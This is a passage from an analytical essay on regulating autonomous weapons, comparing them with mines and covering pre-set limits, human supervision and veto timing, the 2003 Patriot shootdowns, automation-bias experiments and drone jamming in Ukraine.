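The ICRC uses history to argue for acting early. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had fielded either, so none had to give up a weapon already in service. States restricted anti-personnel mines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996, and began joining an outright ban in 1997. Military powers are still reluctant to renounce these mines before their rivals do. In a June 2026 paper, the ICRC adds that early rules would spare developers costly redesigns.

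This argument would support stricter demands on searching weapons than on mines even if both did equal harm, because armies give up less when a new weapon is restricted than when an old one is. It may be the best explanation of why anti-vehicle mines are regulated so lightly.

Arkin thinks it is too late to ban autonomous weapons. "The horse is out of the barn," he writes, citing Patriot missiles, the Phalanx, loitering munitions and anti-tank mines, and he compares a ban to Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on the crossbow. His argument is persuasive against a ban on all autonomous weapons. It is weaker against the ICRC's proposal, which would ban only unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and would regulate the kinds Arkin lists. The ICRC says armed forces typically use today's autonomous weapons against objects.

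*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, uses the 1996 protocol on mines as its model for regulation. It argues that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban. The record on mines gives this some support, since neither the United States nor Russia has joined the Mine Ban Convention. In 2018 the United States also urged states to encourage innovation in autonomous weapons rather than stigmatise or ban it.

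Some critics call a ban premature because nobody yet knows how well the weapons will perform. Sparrow answers that performance is irrelevant if using such a weapon is wrong in itself. This answer can persuade only people who accept his argument about respect.

### The case for looser rules

A mine cannot tell a child from a soldier. If a new weapon can, it seems perverse to regulate it more tightly. The United States made this argument in 2019, when it told the GGE that a system able to target enemy forces as they enter an area could be more discriminate than a marked and monitored minefield or artillery fire. Using the system might then be a precaution that the law of war favours. American officials also cite the CBU-105, an American bomb whose submunitions search for armoured vehicles instead of scattering unguided. In 2017 they had been more careful, saying that states need not always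 choose "smart" weapons over "dumb" ones.

Arkin sets a higher standard by comparing machines with human soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, and future sensors may see through walls. It also need not fit new information to existing beliefs, a human habit that may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin argues that if robots came to obey the law better than soldiers do, there might even be a moral duty to use them.

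When Arkin wrote, his laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily". He also supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards. In a later article, he restricts the weapons to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, but this helps more with recognising objects than with judging what people intend.

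Sparrow agrees that machines might distinguish targets more reliably than people underwater, in the air and against tanks, where targets have distinctive signatures and there may be few civilians about. But he denies that doing better than people is enough. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't plead that other soldiers usually kill three. This is a good reply to Arkin, but it doesn't help anyone defend mines, because a pressure fuse is much less able to meet such a strict standard than a good sensor is.

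Sparrow also argues that although civilians in a war zone may well prefer robots to soldiers, this preference is not meaningful consent to either, because the army is offering them a choice between two threats to their lives.

Scharre's position is harder to classify. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where he worked, told a UN meeting that the sensors that help self-driving cars avoid pedestrians might also spare civilians in war, and that states should not rule this out. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) also says autonomy must be bounded so that failures do not become catastrophic. In a lecture covered by Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Scharre recalled a little girl who was acting as a lookout for the enemy. The law of war allowed his team to shoot her,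 but that was never an option for them. He believes a robot programmed to follow the law would have fired. Better sensors would not have saved her, since the robot would have identified her correctly, and a mine would not have spared her either.

The Americans have the stronger argument about which weapon makes fewer mistakes on the same ground over the same period. But that comparison is limited, because armies want searching weapons largely to cover more ground.

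### A rough calculation

A better sensor lowers the chance of a mistake each time the weapon meets a civilian object. A weapon that searches also meets many more of them. A simple formula combines the two effects:

Expected wrong triggers ≈ r × A × T × f

Here r is the number of civilian objects that arrive per square kilometre per hour, A is the area in square kilometres, T is the time in hours, and f is the chance that the weapon wrongly treats a civilian object as a target. The total cannot exceed the number of munitions. The figures below are invented for illustration. In all of them, r is 0.05, or one arrival per square kilometre every 20 hours.

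| Illustrative case | A (km²) | T (hours) | f | Expected wrong triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minefield, one month | 0.1 | 720 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Short patrol | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Month-long patrol by many weapons | 100 | 720 | 0.02 | 72 |

The short patrol covers a thousand times the minefield's area but is expected to do far less harm, because it is brief and its sensor rejects 98% of civilian objects. If it lasted a month with the same sensor and area, it would be expected to make twenty times as many mistakes as the minefield. It would reach the minefield's expected total after 36 hours. To do no worse than the minefield over the whole month, it would need a false-match rate of one in a thousand.

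If the mines had the better sensor, the expected number of mistakes would fall from 3.6 to 0.07. On these figures, if either type of mine deserves looser rules, it is the sensor-fused mine rather than a pressure mine in the same field. Pressure mines left in the ground for 600 days would match the month-long patrol's 72 wrong triggers, provided the field held at least that many mines. The rules don't require an expiry date for hand-laid anti-vehicle mines, which looks hard to defend on these figures.

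The model assumes that civilians are equally common everywhere and behave the same way whatever happens, although fences, warnings and the first explosion all keep people away from a minefield. Setting f at 1 for mines overstates the danger, because a car can cross a minefield without touching a mine. The model may understate the danger from the patrol, because a weapon that passes the same car ten times has ten chances to make a mistake, and an enemy may be trying to fool it. The formula also counts a bus and an empty van as one mistake each. It leaves out the military value of the weapon, the harm that an alternative such as artillery would do, the chance that a supervisor stops a strike in time, and considerations of respect and responsibility.

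An average also doesn't show how mistakes cluster. If the software confuses one common model of tractor with an armoured vehicle, every weapon that runs it will make the same mistake. A force might make almost no wrong strikes for months, then move into a farming district at harvest time and hit dozens of tractors in a few days.

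## Limits set before the weapon is switched on

The crew of a radar-hunting weapon does not choose which radar it hits, so the crew can control the strike only through the limits it sets before launch. According to Varella, France told the UN talks in May 2025 that a weapon's compliance with the law depends on the quality of the framework people define for it, with limits in time, space and objectives.

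### What each limit needs and how it fails

A radar hunter's target profile is a library of signals. The receiver measures features such as a signal's frequency and the interval between its pulses, and the weapon attacks if they match an entry. The user has to know what the enemy's radars transmit and what else in the area transmits something similar. The weapon may attack a civilian transmitter whose signal happens to match, or a decoy the enemy has built to match. Even if it identifies radars perfectly, it will attack one in a school playground as readily as one in an empty field, because the library contains nothing about a radar's surroundings.

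Adding one type of target to a weapon can change how much its user needs to know. iPRAW, a research panel on the regulation of autonomous weapons, compared a system that intercepts incoming munitions with one that also fires back at their source. It suggested that people could control the interceptor partly through its design. That is much harder for the system that fires back, because a shell in flight has nobody inside it, but the gun that fired it may be close to civilians.

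An area limit is usually a geofence, a boundary stored as coordinates. The weapon compares its position with the boundary and turns back at the edge. The user must know what is inside the boundary and what could enter it. Jamming or false satellite signals can throw off the weapon's estimate of its own position. Designers can also mistakenly apply the fence to the aircraft but not its targets, so that a weapon inside the boundary homes in on a radar several kilometres outside. Preventing this requires the weapon to locate the radar, and a passive receiver can measure a signal's direction more easily than the distance to its source. Persi Paoli and colleagues list geofencing precision among the specifications that planners could derive from a weapon's intended use. An error of 200 metres that may not matter at sea could put the wrong street inside the fence in a city.

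A timer is easy to build, but to set it the user has to know how quickly the area changes. Fuel capacity is a poor basis for the setting, because how long a weapon can stay in the air has no bearing on how long the commander's information stays accurate.

When each munition can strike only once, the crew can limit the number of strikes by launching fewer munitions. Limiting strikes is harder when several munitions search for the same battery. If they cannot communicate, three may dive on one radar, or one may destroy a radar that no longer matters because the rest of the battery is already out of action. The user therefore needs to know roughly how many targets there are and the military value of destroying each. A limit on strikes also does not improve accuracy, so a weapon permitted only one strike may still hit the wrong object.

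Limits on area, time and number also have a legal purpose. Article 36 (2016) warned that "an attack" might be defined so broadly that human legal judgement became meaningless. If a commander could release fifty munitions over a province for a week and call it one attack, a single decision would cover every strike.

These limits offer little protection if the software can change them. The weapon may need to choose its own route, but it should not be able to add a target type, enlarge its area or extend its mission. The user must know which settings the software can alter and whether it goes on learning after launch. Developers can freeze the software and lock the mission file so that only an authorised person can edit it. A vague order is still dangerous. "Suppress the air defences in this district" could cover a radar, a command post or the generator that powers both, and the generator may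 also supply a village. Locking the settings would not prevent an attack on the generator, because the original order was broad enough to allow it.

Finally, the weapon has to end its mission safely. University of York guidance on human control distinguishes systems that can be turned off without undesirable consequences from those that must keep operating to remain safe. If safety depends on automatic shutdown, people need enough confidence beforehand that it will work. A mine can deactivate where it lies, but a flying munition has to come down, so it must disarm itself and crash, explode in the air or dive into a spot the crew has chosen. The user needs to know what is under it and how often the mechanism fails, because a failure may leave a live warhead on the ground, much like an unexploded submunition.

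### A radar moves beside a hospital

Suppose an enemy air-defence battery has several truck-mounted radars in 40 square kilometres of farmland. A commander plans to send one loitering munition that homes in on their signals and has no link back to its crew. A reconnaissance aircraft takes the last pictures of the area at 9.40. The crew will launch at 10.00, and the flight takes 25 minutes.

Before launch, the commander checks that no airport or weather station nearby uses similar signals. Staff then map the homes, schools and hospitals. Because the trucks can move, the commander has to consider every place in the area that they could reach before the mission ends, even if their present positions are safe to hit. The commander then weighs the possible harm in those places against the value of destroying one radar. The commander must also choose where the weapon will go if it finds nothing,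 and ask whether another method would put civilians at less risk. Persi Paoli and colleagues give a cyber-operation as an example.

At 10.10, with the weapon in the air, one of the trucks drives off. At 10.30 it stops beside a hospital and switches on its radar. The signal matches the library, the truck is inside the geofence, and the timer is still running, so none of these limits prevents an attack.

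A large enough no-strike zone drawn by the commander around the hospital should keep the weapon from attacking. Suppose the warhead endangers people within 50 metres and the weapon may misjudge a radar's position by up to 100 metres. If the zone extends only 100 metres from the hospital, the weapon could still hit a truck right beside the wall. The zone needs to extend at least 150 metres. If the hospital isn't on the map, perhaps because doctors have only just moved into an empty school, the weapon attacks.

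The radar remains a military objective, and the enemy may have broken its own duty to protect civilians by putting it there. The attacker must still weigh the harm to patients. Someone who did so at 10.30 might find a strike acceptable if the truck stood far enough from the wards. But no one makes that assessment at 10.30, so an investigator would probably judge the commander mainly on what was knowable at 10.00. A hospital on every public map would count heavily in that judgement, while a clinic that opened at 10.15 would hardly count at all.

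### How long the commander's information lasts

The time limit is meant to make surprises like the new clinic unlikely. Suppose that changes big enough to alter the commander's judgement happen at random, on average once every M hours. The chance that none has happened t hours after the last observation is e^(−t/M). If the commander accepts a probability p that the information is out of date by the end of the mission, the longest permissible time is:

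t = −M × ln(1 − p)

With p at 5%, t is about a twentieth of M. The law sets no such percentage, and the figures below are invented.

| Illustrative scene | Average time between relevant changes | Longest time since last observation |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea with little traffic | 100 hours | 5 hours 8 minutes |
| Farmland, as in the example | 20 hours | 62 minutes |
| Edge of a town | 4 hours | 12 minutes |
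| City with a mobile launcher | 30 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

In the farmland, the time limit runs from the pictures at 9.40 until about 10.42. The weapon arrives at 10.25, so it may search for 17 minutes. At the edge of a town, the limit would have passed before the crew could launch. The model makes a strike like the one on the hospital less likely, but it could still happen, since 10.30 is inside the limit. The commander has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

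The limits also depend on one another. If doubling the area doubles the number of relevant changes, the permitted time halves. Some changes are not random. If a school lets its pupils out at three o'clock, the weapon has to stop before then, even if the average rate of change would allow it to run longer. The average is also nearly useless when an air-defence crew moves after every transmission.

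Persi Paoli and colleagues included a harder version of the case in a set of scenarios written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, UNIDIR previewed the scenarios in March 2026 as a "field manual" and built four workshops around them during the GGE's last session. In one scenario, a fictional state wants to destroy a mobile missile launcher and its radar in a crowded city. The launcher moves between narrow streets, transmits only briefly and imitates civilian communications.

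Users can vary the scenario's conditions. In the favourable version, several sensors agree on the launcher's position to within a block, few civilians are near it, and it stays put long enough for deliberate targeting. In the adverse version, rooftop antennas use overlapping frequencies, the streets are busy, and the launcher may soon disappear deeper into the city. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what could keep the proportionality assessment valid until just before each strike, and what the weapon will do if it loses contact or cannot find its target, but they leave the legal answers to states.

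In the favourable version, tight limits might be enough, such as one block, a few minutes and one strike. It's hard to see what limits would work in the adverse version, because the signals are an unreliable guide to the target and the commander's information may be out of date before the weapon arrives. The launcher's mobility makes that information go out of date and also puts the commander under pressure to hurry. Another option in the scenario is to strike the launcher while it drives between firing positions, but that would be even harder to assess in advance because its surroundings change with every street.

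### The same limits in a minefield

A fenced and guarded minefield whose mines deactivate themselves uses nearly all of these limits. Its area and end date are fixed, each mine can explode only once, and there is usually no software that could change the plan. This goes beyond Amended Protocol II, which requires either a guarded fence or self-deactivation when soldiers lay anti-personnel mines by hand.

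The best justification for allowing a crude mine 30 days when a weapon with a good receiver gets 62 minutes is the fence around the minefield. A guarded fence keeps people out and so makes the changes that matter less frequent, whereas a geofence restrains the weapon but has no effect on who enters the area. By the same 5% standard, a 30-day minefield would be acceptable if events such as a child getting through a gap in the fence happened no more than about once in 19 months. Good guards on a quiet border might manage that, but it seems much less likely in a war where the front is moving and families are fleeing across the fields at night.

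Unfenced mines scattered by aircraft do badly by this standard, even if every one expires on time. Nothing slows changes on the ground, and over 30 days a farming district is likely to change from what the pilot last saw.

### The Chair's question

In 2025 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, asked whether limits of this kind can amount to sufficient human control. He circulated a background paper on context-appropriate human judgement and control and put three questions to an online consultation on 28 May. The first was whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target. The second was whether people can sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. The third was which features of the situation should determine how much control is needed and when.

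Human Rights Watch (2025) interpreted the paper as implying that kill switches are a form of direct control and pre-set parameters a form of indirect control. It complained that the two terms remained unclear, but endorsed the paper's caution that the value of pre-set parameters depends on their quality.

Varella reports that Australia, Brazil, France and Germany all said direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects and engages a target. France wanted the operator to be able to monitor the weapon's reliability during deployment, and said some situations would call for more direct control, such as deactivating the weapon where feasible. Austria held that people need control in both the development and engagement phases. It regarded indirect control as different in quality from direct control, but not necessarily earlier.

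Eleven European states also submitted a joint working paper on the "human element" in 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists them as Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Seven of them had submitted a joint paper to the GGE in 2022.

The sponsors' positions differ in emphasis. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) describes Germany as wanting control both in a weapon's design and in its use. France also places control in programming and in defining the mission, with the degree and timing depending on the system and the context. The Netherlands and several Nordic states stress operational context over rigid definitions.

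Germany also maintains that humans must make the decision over life and death. If human control comes mostly before target selection, that requirement is met only if setting the weapon's limits counts as making the decision. Someone who looks at a block and then confines the weapon to it for three minutes has arguably decided. It is much less convincing to say so of someone who approves a list of signals and a province.

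### Nobody there to notice

Human Rights Watch objects that control should be exercised "at the time of attack, not long before", because the user has to judge proportionality in a complex and rapidly changing environment. In the example of the unmapped hospital, every limit worked as the commander intended, but the weapon still struck beside the wards. The duty to call off an unlawful attack helps little in such a case, because nobody who could have noticed the problem was watching.

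Supporters of advance limits can reply that the commander should choose a mission so short, in a place so empty, that there is little to notice. Ireland suggested that weapons on the open sea might need less direct control than weapons in cities. Human Rights Watch accepts that absolute human control isn't required, and says the value of pre-set parameters depends on how far ahead people set them. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, at least about a 17-minute search over farmland. A crew can't recall an artillery shell either, but the shell lands near the place they chose, whereas a radar-hunting weapon goes wherever the radar has gone.

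The reply assumes that the user can predict what the weapon will do within its limits. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the Chair's draft had dropped a requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it.

Another reply is to enable the weapon to detect some changes itself. Persi Paoli and colleagues repeatedly ask whether its makers have programmed it to detect civilians and protected objects and to suspend the attack. If the weapon detected half of the relevant changes and suspended the attack each time, the permitted time in the calculation above would double. If it detected 90%, the permitted time would be ten times as long. A receiver that detects only radar signals would miss almost all of these changes, so the weapon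 would need a camera or some other sensor. It would also respond only to the kinds of change its makers had foreseen, and an enemy who learned how it worked could protect radars by parking ambulances beside them.

The United States and Article 36 disagree about much else, but both objected to passages in the Chair's paper that described weapons as applying distinction or proportionality themselves. Both regard the programmed rule as a decision that people made earlier.

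Human Rights Watch also doubts that armed forces will keep to the limits. Supporters of cluster munitions used to argue that they would be safe against tanks in a desert, but states repeatedly used them in cities and towns. This is a good reason not to rely on settings that a crew can change before each launch. Manufacturers could instead build in a maximum duration, as they do with mines that expire, though a limit strict enough for a city would make the weapon nearly useless at sea. The history of cluster munitions is also a reason not to rely on supervision, because a force that can ignore a limit on area can also operate the weapon without supervision.

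## Supervising the weapon after it is switched on

If the loitering munition had carried a camera and a datalink, its crew might have noticed ambulances outside the unmapped hospital, a converted school, at 10.30 and called off the dive. Limits on area and time reflect only what people knew when they set them. Supervisors can respond to later changes, but only if they can see them and their command to stop reaches the weapon in time.

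### What the operator sees and what a stop does

Approval of each strike and active oversight differ most when the operator does nothing. A weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while a weapon under active oversight attacks unless the operator vetoes the strike. A slow or distracted operator will therefore miss a target under an approval rule, but may let the weapon kill a bystander under a veto rule. Holding fire can also be dangerous, since a ship's crew may die if it fails to approve a shot at an incoming missile. This is a good reason to let defensive weapons fire unless the operator vetoes the shot.

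A drone pilot usually has video, which may show children near a truck. The crew of an air-defence battery sees symbols on a screen that show how a computer has classified each object. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list the clutter on the display of the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The clutter included defended areas, masked terrain, predicted intercept points and false targets, for which the simulators had not prepared operators.

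Software can also narrow a commander's options before the commander sees them. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines a targeting screen on which an AI highlights a single building while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. The commander can still refuse, but the software has already selected which options to show.

The effect of a stop command depends on when it arrives. Before launch, it means holding fire. Once a loitering munition is diving, it may mean pulling up or steering into an empty field, and in the last second or two it may have no effect because the aircraft can't turn fast enough. Someone who supervises a group of weapons must also be able to halt them all, because weapons that run the same software can fail in the same way.

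### Time for a veto

A veto works only if everything that has to happen fits into the time left:

alert + assessment + action + link delay ≤ time until impact

In a hypothetical case, a weapon picks a target ten seconds before impact. The operator needs two seconds to notice the alert, eight to assess the picture and two to press the right control, and the signal takes one second to reach the weapon. That makes 13 seconds, so the command arrives three seconds after impact, although the force could still truthfully say that a person was on the loop.

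Cutting the assessment to five seconds would barely close the gap, and the veto exists to allow that assessment. An earlier alert would be better. At 50 metres per second, a weapon covers 650 metres in 13 seconds, so it would have to recognise its target from at least that far away, and in practice from further, because it also needs room to turn. If its sensor can't do that, the weapon could circle until the operator answers, but then each strike needs the operator's approval.

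### Enough attention to go round

A supervisor with plenty of time for one alert may not have enough for all of them. The attention needed each hour is the number of weapons multiplied by the alerts each raises per hour and the time each alert takes. In a second invented example, one person supervises 20 weapons, each weapon raises six alerts an hour, and each alert takes a minute. The alerts require two hours of attention every hour, so the supervisor must skip half of them, give each one half the time it needs, or fall further behind.

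Alerts from ten weapons would fill the hour exactly, but ten is still too many because the alerts arrive at random and sometimes overlap. The table applies a standard queueing formula to such alerts, assuming each takes exactly a minute.

| Weapons per supervisor (illustrative) | Attention needed per hour | Chance that a new alert finds the supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes | 10% | 3 seconds |
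| 2 | 12 minutes | 20% | 8 seconds |
| 5 | 30 minutes | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 8 | 48 minutes | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 120 minutes | Almost certain | Keeps growing |

In theory, a supervisor of five weapons is free for half of each hour, but the average alert still waits 30 seconds, three times as long as the entire window in the example of the failed veto.

In a four-day US Air Force experiment, operators with AI tools made target decisions faster and under less mental strain, according to TechCentral.ie's *US Air Force tests combat applications of AI* (2025). This helps supervision only if operators catch as many mistakes when they decide faster, and if the military doesn't use the time saved to give each operator more weapons to supervise.

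### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The first, in March, was a British Tornado returning from a mission. The Patriot's computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew thought they were under attack. *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (The Times, 2004) says the battery had 60 seconds to decide. By the calculation above, that is ample time for a veto.

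The crew lacked a good way to check the classification. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the British inquiry also blamed the Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. The battery was in "autonomous mode" because of a communications problem. In air defence, this means that a battery is operating without direction from higher command, not that it fires by itself.

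On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Having three sets of operators adds little protection if they all rely on the same faulty information.

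Knowledge from outside the system can help its operators. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who saw operators in a Patriot command post staring intently at their screens when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The system had been showing missiles that did not exist.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed their procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". If that is right, the procedures were inadequate. MIT Technology Review reported that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, concluded that the batteries' operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust it.

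The fullest explanation comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist whose team at the US Army Research Laboratory studied the shootdowns. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes how engineers gradually automated the system over 25 years, until the operators' main job was to supervise it. Nobody had worked out which tasks remained for the operators or whether they could do them. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training never covered this. The army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions, drilled them in routines, and encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question".

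Hawley warns against putting too much blame on the operators, who did what the army had taught them. The army's own inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. The Defense Science Board recommended more human control over engagements, along with training in confusing situations that contained "unbriefed surprises".

American crews fired in 11 engagements. Nine succeeded against ballistic missiles and two were mistakes, an error rate of 18%. This rate doesn't measure how often supervision failed, because it leaves out every friendly aircraft that the crews correctly let pass. It is also more than twenty years old, but similar mistakes still happen. In December 2024 an American warship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril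 of AI*. Both crew members ejected.

People can also go wrong by ignoring the machine. The combat system of the USS *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this under stress, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

### Do operators trust the machine too much?

Experiments have found both automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

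The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure peaked at 25% among those who knew a little more and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more trusting, although changing an answer is not always a mistake.

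That survey dates from 2022 and covered the general public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated chance of about 8% of following it, and the public about 18%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, though some participants may have been confident in their own answers.

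Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they can't prove it. The cadets had also done much better in the practice rounds, although their better results remained after a statistical adjustment for this.

An experiment with serving soldiers found aversion to targeting software rather than bias towards it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes how a replica of a real military targeting system was tested on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers recommended it than when the software did, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He describes the experiment as a single study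 with clear limitations. It compares trust in software with trust in officers, so it can't show whether the soldiers checked either one's recommendations carefully enough.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which Australian officer cadets operated a simulated remote-controlled gun. The cadets watched clips of a person appearing and decided whether to shoot. Software labels on the screen were correct, incorrect or absent. The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of either the 54 cadets who saw clear footage or the 27 who saw blurred footage, though a modest effect could go undetected in groups this small.

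The cadets' own judgement was a bigger problem. In one set of clear clips, they had an estimated 94% chance of deciding correctly when a figure in military clothing produced a rifle, but only a 32% chance when the same figure produced an oddly shaped camera. Most cadets would therefore have shot the person with the camera. They were usually confident in their decisions, even when they were wrong.

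Other research does suggest automation bias. The Houston Herald reports that in two simulated drone-warfare experiments, an AI strongly influenced the 558 participants even though it disclosed its limitations.

The evidence does not support the common claim that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. But none of the three military experiments reproduces the conditions of the Patriot crews, whose superiors had taught them to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures can cause over-reliance even if its soldiers have no bias toward trusting computers.

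In Gaza, Israel used software called Lavender to suggest suspected combatants as targets, and accounts of its use conflict. *Black Box Warfare*, quoted in a reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), mentions reports that operators approved some suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders accepted.

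The number of targets may matter more than the psychology of the people checking them. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 in a day. Spending 20 minutes checking each of the 50 would take almost 17 hours of work a day, while spending 20 seconds on each would take 17 minutes. An understaffed headquarters has a strong reason to choose the shorter check, however sceptical its officers are.

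These experiments are also better evidence about approval than about active oversight, because the participants had to decide every case. Someone overseeing a weapon may watch it work correctly for hours and then have to notice, without any prompt, that it is about to make a mistake. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not test for a failure to notice.

### What a supervisor is worth

Suppose a weapon would make ten wrong strikes over a campaign without supervision. If a supervisor has time to consider six of them and recognises the mistake in half of those, the supervisor can prevent three. Sparing three groups of civilians is well worth the cost of a salary and a radio link, even though the other seven strikes still happen.

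A nominal supervisor is most dangerous when commanders relax other limits because a person is watching. If they double the search area, the weapon may meet twice as many civilian vehicles and attempt 20 wrong strikes instead of ten. A supervisor who still stops 30% of them leaves 14, which is worse than the original ten. The supervisor would probably stop a smaller share, because a larger area also produces more alerts.

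### What jamming has done to the human link

All of this depends on the operator still being able to communicate with the weapon. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio signals that carry video to the pilot and commands to the drone.

The usual response to a drone losing its link with the pilot is a function called target lock. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, explains it in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). The pilot finds and marks an object. Software on the drone then tracks the object and steers towards it until impact, even if the link fails. Many modern Ukrainian drones have this function. One of them, the Hornet, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal but can lose contact in a steep dive even when nobody is jamming it.

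Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, similarly reports that people still fly the drones by hand until neural networks take over for the final stretch. He adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

Target lock preserves approval of each strike, because a person chooses the particular object to attack. But it can remove active oversight, since nobody can call off the attack once the link to the drone is lost. If a pilot marks a truck a kilometre away and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it takes 36 seconds to arrive, and the truck could stop beside a bus in that time.

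Ukraine's "Spiderweb" operation of June 2025 further widened the gap between a person's choice and the strike. Ukrainian forces used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian airbases. When the drones lost their signal, they continued along programmed routes and struck the targets that people had designated, according to 24 Канал. Ukraine's defence ministry also says it has technology that automates up to 95% of the process of intercepting enemy drones. The operator still chooses the target, which is a more important part of the process than the remaining 5% suggests.

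Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described using Bumblebee drones that can pick out and attack a target with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). LB.ua also reports that a Russian Molniya drone hit a filling station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people. Analysis of the wreckage reportedly showed that the drone had selected its target itself, though wreckage is better evidence of a drone's software than of what its crew told it to look for.

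Such attacks do not yet seem typical. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones "has not yet arrived", but she thinks hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years. Jamming is only one reason to make drones autonomous. A representative of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics told reporters that autonomy also lets one operator control more drones at once, which helps a smaller army but leaves less attention for each drone.

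ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that autonomy is most useful in the same conditions where automation bias is strongest and no human fail-safe exists. Jamming can at least remove the human fail-safe, by cutting the operator's link to the weapon. A rule that demanded constant control, which Türkiye has rejected, would prohibit even target lock whenever that link failed.

Designers therefore have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact. If it breaks off every attack, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it carries on, jamming removes the veto that was supposed to protect civilians. A reasonable compromise is to let the drone finish an attack on an object its pilot has already marked but not search for another. A drone that may go on searching needs limits, set in advance, that are strict enough to be acceptable without supervision, because the enemy can end supervision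 by jamming the link.

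## What the Red Cross and campaign groups ask for

A rule for autonomous weapons has to cover what a weapon does once nobody can reach it. The ICRC wants users to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene in time and switch it off, all "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that isn't feasible, it says the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. It cites a 1907 treaty as a precedent, in which states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless if their users lost control of them.

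The ICRC does not demand live supervision of every strike, although it comes closer to this than the main campaign groups, Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Article 36. None of the four asks that a person approve each attack on a tank or a radar. All four would ban autonomous weapons that target people, even if a person supervised them.

### Two bans and five limits

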